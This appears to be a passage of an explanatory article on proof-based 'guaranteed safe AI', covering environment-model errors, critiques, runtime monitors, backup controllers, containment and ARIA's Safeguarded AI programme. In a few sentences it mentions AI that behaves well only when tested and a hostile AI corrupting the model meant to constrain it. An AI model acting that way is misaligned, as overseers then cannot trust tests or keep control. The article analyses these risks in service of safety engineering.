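Test data can put an upper bound on the formula's ε, which cannot be derived from the proof or the environment model. If the error rate is ε and errors are independent, the probability of no errors in N steps is (1 − ε)^N, which falls to 5 percent when N is about 3/ε. To be 95 percent confident that ε is below 0.001, testers therefore need about 3,000 steps without an error. Guaranteeing safety over 1,000 steps with probability 0.999 requires an ε of about one in a million, and showing that with the same confidence takes about 3 million steps without an error.

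The same calculation applies to testing the AI directly. Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without the test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. The conclusion is only probable because a car that averages one failure per million miles would still pass that test 37 percent of the time. Reducing that chance to 5 percent takes 3 million miles without an intervention.

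Testing the environment model can reveal errors sooner than counting accidents, because the model can be wrong without anybody getting hurt. If one model error in a hundred causes an accident, comparing the model's predictions with what happens will reveal errors a hundred times as often as waiting for accidents. *When World Models Lie* (2026) applies this idea to robots with a safety filter, which assesses whether the robot is in danger of reaching an unsafe state. Errors in a learned environment model can make such a filter overconfident in unsafe regions. The proposed method estimates the model's prediction error from observations while the robot is running and corrects the safety estimate for it.

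These data provide little evidence about conditions that did not occur in the tests. Three million steps on dry roads, for example, provide no evidence about driving on ice. If most of the uncertainty comes from a single shared unknown, the number of different environments tested matters much more than the number of steps. The error rate can also be much higher than in the tests if an attacker exploits the model's errors or a planner tends to select plans that the model gets wrong. The model of the chemical works would make almost no errors on randomly chosen plans, but a planner could still select the few it gets wrong.

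Without suitable data, ε has to come from the track record of similar models or from expert judgement. Both have the same weaknesses as the estimates, discussed earlier, of how often risk calculations are unsound. An expert who chooses ε = 10⁻⁹ can produce an impressive guarantee, but it rests on that expert's opinion.

Advocates of safety proofs recommend them because they consider testing inadequate, but they then need tests to establish ε. They can reasonably answer that testing an environment model is more useful than testing an AI, because measurements of how tyres grip the road remain valid when somebody replaces the software. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect developers to reuse specifications and verification methods for new systems at little extra cost. But AI systems that rely on the same environment model also share its errors.

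### Dickson's critique

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* makes the most detailed public case against the proposal. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes and answers it. Dickson's main point is the first premise of the dominance argument. He expects any guarantees to apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world.

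His example is the *Perseverance* rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal methods to show that the onboard software would not fail because of bugs in its code. Their guarantee did not cover the physical landing or even a faulty transistor in the computer. The example fairly describes what engineers had proved, but it is weaker evidence of what they could prove, since nobody had tried to prove that the landing would succeed.

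Dickson also argues that a proof about the physical world needs detailed data about its starting state, which people often cannot get. The reply is that only models that make exact predictions need such detailed data. Rough data is enough to predict that a quantity will stay below some limit. This answers the objection for a stable system, such as a large tank of water that warms slowly. But in a chaotic system, such as the fish pond, a limit calculated from rough data soon becomes too high to be useful.

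The sharpest disagreement is about machines that make DNA to order. Dalrymple and colleagues want an AI to verify that a requested sequence carries little risk of harm. Dickson objects that predicting how dangerous a new virus is would require simulating an entire human body. The reply is that it is enough to check whether any of the virus's proteins can get it into a human cell. This would require modelling each viral protein together with each protein on the surface of human cells, in a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair lets the virus in, it cannot infect people. The test would also reject some useful sequences, such as certain gene therapies.

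The narrower question is an improvement because it replaces an impossible simulation with one that, according to the reply, is only beyond current capabilities. But it also shows how a proof can omit a danger. The specification that Dalrymple and colleagues propose for these machines covers toxic substances as well as pathogens. A toxin can poison people without any virus entering their cells, so a sequence for making one might pass the test. The dominance argument is about gaps that experts would not notice, whereas biologists would notice this one at once.

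Another reply uses the example of Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned to play in a simulation. The ball's contact with the soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to simulate, so the engineers used a simple model with three extra springs instead. In tests, the robot won 13 of 29 matches against people, including all those against beginners. This shows that a crude model can be good enough to win some table-tennis matches, where a wrong prediction loses a point. The reply includes the concession that the spring model had no certified limit on its error, which a safety proof would need.

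Dickson thinks advocates of safety proofs hope to prove failure rates of zero, when only estimates are possible. According to the reply, this is a false choice, because a proof can also establish that a probability is at most 1 percent. That is correct, and such a limit is much more informative than a rough estimate, but it applies only to what happens in the model.

Finally, Dickson asks how anyone could know that the machine in front of them is the one described in the proof, with no hidden defects or back doors. The reply proposes cryptographic checks and tamper-resistant hardware. In 2026, Ammann still lists the problem as one of the programme's open challenges.

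### Are adequate models possible?

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world might be too complex for a sufficiently accurate model, and gave three answers to it.

A model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens when the model is less reliable. This works well for uncertainties that engineers can specify. If they are unsure whether the friction coefficient of a wet road is 0.4 or 0.6, they can require the proof to hold for every value in that range. It works poorly for variables missing from the model, because the engineers must either think of the missing variable or choose ε to cover it. The guarantee then depends on how reliable they believe the model is, which may differ from its actual reliability. The historical record of measurements of physical constants suggests that they will overestimate it.

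They also answer that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that an environment model at least makes them explicit. Other methods do rely on such assumptions. Testing, for example, assumes that future conditions will resemble the tests, which fails if an AI recognises when people are testing it. Explicit assumptions are also useful because people can check them. A regulator can send surveyors to confirm that no road is steeper than 6 percent. But a model makes explicit only the assumptions that its makers wrote down. Readers of the level-road equation will notice that it lacks a term for slope only if they already know that slopes matter.

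Dalrymple and colleagues go further and infer that if nobody can model the world well enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by any method. This does not follow, because doctors can learn from large trials that a drug is safe at a certain dose, even without an adequate model of how it works in the body. A trial exposes the drug to everything that affects real patients, including causes that no doctor has thought of, whereas a model contains only the causes that its makers put in. The inference is more plausible for very rare harms, or for an AI that behaves well only during tests, because a trial would not be enough in those cases either.

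One argument that the world can be modeled accurately enough for safety proofs is based on the dangers of AI. In many of the scenarios that worry researchers most, an AI makes complicated plans against people's interests and carries them out reliably. It could do this only if it could predict the world well. So if AI can become that dangerous, sufficiently accurate models must be possible.

A harmful plan requires much less knowledge than a safety proof. A burglar needs to know about one unlocked window, while the householder needs to know about every way into the house. The burglar can also try another window if the first is locked, whereas a proof has to be right about every case in advance. An AI might therefore be able to plan reliable harm with a model far too narrow to prove safety. However, someone who holds that the world is too chaotic for anyone to predict cannot consistently fear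 AI systems that plan far ahead.

The model might also exist only inside the dangerous AI, in a form that people cannot read. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves write that a highly accurate model of human behaviour would amount to an artificial general intelligence. Verifiers would need such a model, or a safe substitute for it, before anyone ran the system they wanted to check. An AI doesn't need an accurate model to cause harm by accident, since a planner with a poor model of the river can poison it without predicting the result.

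### Where advocates draw the line

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the proposal and recommends it for domains that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics do not dominate, such as electricity grids and supply chains. It considers the approach less suitable where the outcome depends on what particular individuals do, unless their actions average out over a large population. It also calls the approach unpromising for chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safety for a domain as open as ordinary language. The proposal's advocates thus accept much of the dominance argument for chatbots and decisions by individuals.

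The defenders disagree with Dickson mainly about the systems in between, and about how much AI will help people build environment models for them. Dickson expects AI to help with proofs but much less with models. The defenders expect AI assistants to suggest parts of a model, look for contradictions and generate surprising cases for human experts to consider. They would not automate the work completely, since an unreliable or hostile AI could then introduce errors into the model that is supposed to constrain it. Such an assistant could well remind an engineer about slopes, but it is uncertain whether it would also find something no expert has thought of.

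The British research programme originally concentrated on control systems for physical processes, but it has since moved towards more closed environments, with cybersecurity as its first application. Dalrymple attributed the change to the speed of AI progress and the faster feedback from software, so it is not evidence that the programme found physical environments impossible to model. Ammann still plans to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. For scientific models of the climate, epidemics or the economy, she suggests that verifiers may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness, but a consistent climate model can still give a wrong forecast.

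## Ways to protect a safety proof against a wrong environment model

Engineers have several methods for keeping a system safe even if its environment model is inexact or wrong. Each replaces the assumption that the model is right with a weaker one, and some of these assumptions are much weaker than others.

### Models that allow more than can happen

A safety proof can tolerate an inexact model as long as the model leaves nothing out. A *sound over-approximation* is a model that allows every behaviour the real system can show, and possibly more. Let F(x) be the set of states that the real system can reach in one step from state x, and let G(x) be the set that the model allows. The model is sound if

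F(x) ⊆ G(x) for every state x

Every real sequence of events is then also a possible sequence in the model. If the verifier shows that no sequence in the model ends in an accident, no real one does either. But the model may also contain accidents that could never happen, so the verifier may reject a safe system.

The paper *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* distinguishes soundness, where everything that follows from the model is true, from completeness, where everything true follows from the model. It argues that safety guarantees mainly require soundness. Its example, the earlier prediction that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, can be sound in this sense and may be all that a proof needs.

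Suppose that a tank of water starts at 20 degrees and its heater warms it by between 0.7 and 1.3 degrees a minute. An engineer doesn't know this range but is sure that the tank cannot warm by more than 2 degrees a minute. The engineer can then prove that the water will be at 40 degrees or less after ten minutes, without knowing how it circulates. After 16 minutes, the model allows temperatures up to 52 degrees, although the real tank cannot be above 41, so the engineer cannot prove that the water is below a safety limit between those two temperatures.

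The proof depends on the water heating by no more than 2 degrees a minute. If strong sunlight also heats the tank and raises the total to 3.5 degrees a minute, the water reaches 55 degrees in ten minutes. The model would then be too narrow, and nothing in the proof could reveal this.

Much of the mathematics for combining such models is still being developed. Safeguarded AI, a British research programme, has funded 22 theory projects to create a common language for this mathematics. The language is meant to represent several sources of uncertainty and to soundly over-approximate a wide range of applications.

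### People as unrestricted choices

Listing people's possible actions without assigning probabilities, as suggested earlier, is also a sound over-approximation, as long as the list is complete. The proof then covers even someone who is trying to cause an accident.

A sta­fety proof might assume only that pedestrians move no faster than 6 feet per second, a brisk walk. With the reaction time and deceleration from the earlier braking example, a car at 20 miles per hour takes 4.7 seconds to stop. In that time a pedestrian could walk 28 feet. The proof therefore has to assume that anyone ahead within 28 feet of the car's path may step into it, which would rule out 20 miles per hour on most busy streets.

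Better engineering reduces the distance to 16 feet if the computer reacts in 0.2 seconds instead of 2.2. But some pedestrians run, and at 15 feet per second a runner can cover 40 feet before even the faster-reacting car stops. If engineers leave running out of the model, the theorem will be more useful, but it will not apply to a child chasing a ball.

### The price of a wide set

Uncertainty about a probability also grows as a system runs for longer. Suppose engineers know only that the probability of failure at each step lies between 0.001 and 0.01. If the steps are independent, the risk of at least one failure is as follows:

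| Steps | Lowest risk | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.99% |

A regulator who permits a risk of 20 percent over 100 steps cannot tell from this result whether the system is acceptable. It may well be, since a failure probability of 0.002 per step would give a risk of 18 percent. To show that the system passes, engineers would have to lower the upper limit on the failure probability per step from 0.01 to about 0.0022. If the steps are independent, that takes about 1,340 test steps without a failure, at 95 percent confidence.

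The table, like the earlier formula for errors in the environment model, depends on an assumption of independence. Without that assumption, the risk over 100 steps could be anything from 0.1 to 100 percent. An engineer who drops every doubtful assumption therefore gets a range that is certainly correct but too wide for the regulator to use.

The set needs a boundary to be narrow enough to be useful, and that boundary is an assumption about the form of the model. Somebody has to check that assumptions such as "no more than 2 degrees a minute" and "nobody runs" hold in the real world. They are usually easier to check than an exact model would be, because measuring the heater's maximum output, for example, doesn't require a model of circulation.

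### Switching to a backup controller

A system can also change its behaviour while it is running. Engineers have long used the *simplex architecture* to get good performance from a controller that they cannot verify. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a monitor detects imminent violations of the safety limits, and a switch then hands control to a simpler backup controller. In the classic design, engineers verify the monitor, the switch and the backup, but the main controller can be a neural network that they don't understand.

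The switch has to act early because physical systems have inertia. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as *recoverable* if the backup controller can keep the system safe from that state onward. Designers commonly shrink the set of recoverable states by a margin that depends on how fast the state can change and how often the monitor checks it.

For a car with an obstacle ahead, the backup might be to brake. At 60 miles per hour on a level road, braking takes 328 feet. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car covers up to 8.8 feet between checks, so the monitor must switch to the backup while the obstacle is at least 337 feet away. Beyond that distance, the neural network can drive without restriction.

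On a 6 percent downgrade, the same braking takes 392 feet to stop the car. A car that switches to the backup at 337 feet will hit the obstacle, even if the monitor, the switch and the backup all work as designed. The engineers calculated the recoverable states from the level-road equation, so the backup system contains the same error as the proof. A simplex architecture protects people from a bad controller, but a bad model requires an additional safeguard.

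*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original design covers only faults in the main controller. If an operating system fault crashes the backup controller or the software that decides when to switch, the guarantee no longer holds.

### Checking each plan before using it

Verifying a backup controller in advance can be very difficult. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement by checking the backup's plans during operation. At each time step:

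1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller adds further commands, to make a complete plan that starts with the proposed command and ends somewhere safe.
3. A decision module uses a model of the system to check that the plan stays within the safety limits forever, for every disturbance in a specified set.
4. If the plan passes, the module stores it and carries out its first command. If the plan fails, or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command of the plan already in store.

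For a car, the plan might end with the car stopped at the side of the road. Aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so their plan might end with each one flying in its own circle until a person intervenes.

Mehmood and colleagues prove that if the system starts with a safe plan and the module accepts only safe plans, the system remains safe whatever the two controllers do. This follows because the stored plan is safe at the start, it is still safe after the system carries out the plan's first command, and only another safe plan can replace it.

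In a simulated test of the method, 15 aircraft had to cross a circle at the same time. When neural networks flew the aircraft directly, two aircraft collided. With the decision module, all 15 stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

The theorem depends on step 3, where the module predicts the effects of a plan. Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that the check assumes an accurate model when the system is subject to disturbances, but they consider this not too burdensome because conventional control theory assumes the same. The comparison is fair, but safety still depends on the model's quality as much as before, even though it no longer depends on the controllers' quality. The aircraft test does not address this dependence, because the simulated aircraft presumably obeyed the same equations that the module used to check the controllers' plans.

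### Noticing that the model is wrong

To find errors in the model, a monitor has to compare the model's predictions with what happens. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a monitor could do this for the table-tennis robot, whose spring model of the bat had no certified limit on its error. If the real data departed from the model, the monitor could hand control to a backup.

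This comparison can reveal a model error even if nobody anticipated its cause. On the downgrade, a car that should lose 11.8 feet per second in each second of braking loses only 9.87. A monitor can detect the difference even if the model has no term for slope. The comparison therefore gives some protection against unconceived alternatives that a longer list of models cannot give.

Whether it works in practice depends first on whether the error affects something the system measures. In the earlier example of the chemical works, the most profitable plan poisoned the river. If the instruments record only temperature and pressure inside the plant, every reading may match its prediction even though fish are dying in the river.

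Measurement noise makes detection harder. Suppose each deceleration reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the car takes ten readings a second. An alarm set at 1.5 below the prediction would usually detect the slope, which causes a difference of 1.93, but it would also go off by chance once in 740 readings, or about every 74 seconds of braking. Averaging four readings halves the noise, so the engineers can set the alarm at 1.25, where false alarms are extremely rare and the slope still triggers it more than 99 percent of the time. However, averaging delays the alarm by almost half a second.

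Whether the alarm comes in time depends on the backup. Suppose the obstacle comes into view at 525 feet, as the original proof assumed, and braking starts after the usual 2.2 seconds. The alarm goes off half a second later. The car can still stop if it can brake at 13.9 feet per second squared instead of 11.8, which is easy on dry asphalt. If the road is so slippery that the brakes can manage only 11.8, the car hits the obstacle at about 24 miles per hour despite the alarm.

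The car could not have detected the problem earlier by monitoring its deceleration, because it had not yet braked. Many errors similarly stay hidden until the model has to be right. A monitor is better suited to errors that grow slowly, such as brake wear, which shows at every ordinary stop.

The backup also has to be safe in the real world, not just in the model. Pulling over is a poor choice if a broken-down lorry is blocking the hard shoulder, and switching off a ventilator can endanger the patient. If the backup relies on the same faulty equation as the main controller, handing control to it after an alarm doesn't remove the error. Engineers can reduce this danger by giving the backup a simpler task that depends on fewer facts, such as driving slowly.

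Some systems correct for errors in their model while they run. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) mentions L1-Simplex, a version of the simplex architecture whose backup controller estimates the error in a linear model and compensates for it. Such a controller could detect the weak braking and apply the brakes harder. It is designed for errors within a known bound, so the engineers still have to assume a limit on how wrong the model can be.

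### Verifying a short time ahead

The tank's proof failed after 16 minutes because the possible error had grown. An operator who measures the temperature every ten minutes can restart the calculation from each reading. If the water is at 30 degrees after the first ten minutes, the upper limit after another ten is 50 degrees, whereas a single calculation for the whole 20 minutes would have given a limit of 60.

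The gain is largest in chaotic systems such as the fish pond, where the forecaster's rule, next x = 4x(1 − x), was wrong by at most 0.005 per generation. A cautious forecaster can make it sound by allowing an error of 0.005 either way at every generation. Starting from a density of exactly 0.3, the model then allows these ranges:

| Generation | Densities that the model allows |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.835 to 0.845 |
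| 2 | 0.52 to 0.56 |
| 4 | 0 to 0.07 |
| 6 | 0 to 0.81 |
| 7 | 0 to 1 |

After seven generations, the model has made no false predictions, unlike the original rule, but it now allows every possible density. Someone who counts the fish accurately every second generation can rely on fairly narrow ranges indefinitely.

A safety proof over a short horizon can miss a later accident that is already unavoidable. A car travelling at 60 miles per hour towards an obstacle 300 feet away will not hit it in the next two seconds, because it covers only 176 feet in that time, but it needs 328 feet to stop. The verifier therefore has to show that the system will be in a recoverable state when the horizon ends. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends the black-box simplex architecture for this purpose, since it may be enough to look two steps ahead and confirm that the backup controller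 could still take over.

The article describes the choice of horizon as a trade-off, because a shorter period makes each proof easier but leaves less time to find the next one. Short horizons also do little to prevent harm that takes years to appear. A verifier that checks only one day ahead will approve the release of a chemical that causes cancer after a decade, unless the specification forbids releasing it.

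### Restricting where the system operates

Operators can restrict the system to conditions that the model fits, instead of widening the model to cover more conditions. Engineers call the permitted conditions the *operational design domain*. For the braking proof, the domain might be daytime driving in dry weather on a list of roads that surveyors have found to be level.

This turns an assumption into a rule that people can enforce. It works best where somebody controls the surroundings, as in a fenced warehouse. On public roads, the vehicle has to detect when it is about to leave the domain. Zou observes that a vehicle validated under particular conditions must continuously check during use whether those conditions still hold and how any change affects safety. For example, a camera may detect fog, but the vehicle must also calculate how much to slow down.

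A rule can cover only conditions that somebody thought to include. If nobody realises that slope matters, the list of approved roads will include steep ones. Operators can also wrongly believe that the restriction is in force, as Anthropic's staff did when they ran tests that they thought had no internet access.

Restricting the system's own behaviour gives broader protection. If the car may not exceed 50 miles per hour, it can stop within the same sight distance of 525 feet even if it decelerates at only 7.4 feet per second per second, 37 percent less than the model assumes. This holds whether the cause is a downgrade of up to 13 percent, wet leaves or worn tyres. A lower speed limit covers many possible errors at once, including some the engineers have not thought of, as long as their combined effect is not too large. The drawback is a slower journey on every road, including level ones.

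Operators can also restrict what an AI releases. In *Alignment with Awakening*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple compares unsafe AI to uranium, which is useful inside a suitable containment vessel. The AI works in a container and produces a piece of software, perhaps with a few small neural networks that each do one thing, together with a proof that the software meets certain criteria. Only the software leaves the container. The environment model then has to describe only what this software can affect, which may be far less than what a general-purpose AI could. The model must still describe those effects correctly, and the container must prevent the AI from affecting the outside world in other ways.

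### Building up from physics

The most ambitious remedy is the level 4 environment model described earlier, which rests on the basic laws of physics. Researchers would prove that each simplified model is a sound over-approximation of a more detailed one. For example, they would prove that a model of a fluid allows every behavior that a model of its molecules allows. A chain of such proofs would connect a practical model to theories that physicists have tested extremely well.

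Even elementary physics can expose an omission. While a car brakes, the brakes have to remove its energy of motion and any energy that it gains by going downhill. For each unit of mass,

ad = v²/2 + gh

where a is the deceleration that the brakes provide, d is the braking distance, g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the height that the car loses. On a 6 percent downgrade, h is 0.06d, and the equation gives 392 feet at 60 miles per hour. An engineer who starts from conservation of energy has to account for height, and so is much less likely to forget about hills than one who starts from a formula for level roads.

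A safety proof also needs facts that the laws of physics do not provide. How well a tyre grips wet leaves depends on the rubber, the leaves and the road, and in practice engineers measure it. Nobody can work out from physical laws alone whether a pedestrian is standing behind a parked van. Physics limits the pedestrian's speed only to the speed of light, so a useful limit has to come from knowledge of how fast people move.

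### ARIA's change of course

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the most prominent attempt to put these ideas into practice. It runs from 2024 to the end of 2027. Its original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and by doing so to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

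The programme first chose applications in the physical world and in business. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams received funding. One Oxford project concerned the British electricity grid, which will have to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries. Small changes in how people use these devices could free as much energy as several large power plants, but grid operators have not adopted the relevant AI methods because the methods lack safety guarantees. Another team studied the supply of medicines. Ammann's programme reports that it interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. Such interviews are a sensible way to find out what a model omits before anyone proves a theorem about it.

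ARIA began moving the £18 million from specialised AI systems to verification tools in November 2025, when it announced that it would stop the competition for the money. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, told ARIA that he had thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be good enough to select, because the value of a dedicated team had fallen so much. The programme later cancelled its second round of physical applications and made cybersecurity its first priority, but let existing projects run to their scheduled end.

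According to the thesis that Ammann published in May 2026, the programme made the changes because AI had progressed faster than expected and timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme therefore now aims to make society more resilient, for instance by securing the software that runs critical infrastructure. Its website adds that rapid progress disproved an earlier hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. None of these reasons concerns the difficulty of modelling power grids or supply chains.

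The new thesis keeps several of the remedies. It calls for a framework that covers both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, so that one model can contain probabilities for some quantities and only limits for others. For the tank, engineers might have a measured distribution for the heater's output but only an upper limit for the sunlight. The model would then give a range for the probability that the water exceeds 50 degrees, much as the p-box did for the nozzle's thrust. The thesis also includes monitors that check whether observations are consistent with the environment model. For some physical applications, Ammann envisages certifying a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller as one system.

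These methods can be tested more quickly in cybersecurity than on a power grid. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* describes a £20 million call that will give three to six teams about £2.5 to £3.5 million each to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. Ammann's programme requires the teams to state their assumptions and what they expect an attacker to be able to do. They will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group will attack each verified system.

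Such attacks directly test the environment model. If the proof is correct, an attacker can violate the proven property only by doing something the model excludes, so the team can learn from a successful attack which assumption was false. An unsuccessful attack is weaker evidence about the model, because the next attacker may have more time or a better idea. Ammann lists two open questions, which are how fast the methods can spread from cybersecurity to other kinds of engineering and whether the programme should invite another round of applications in 2027.
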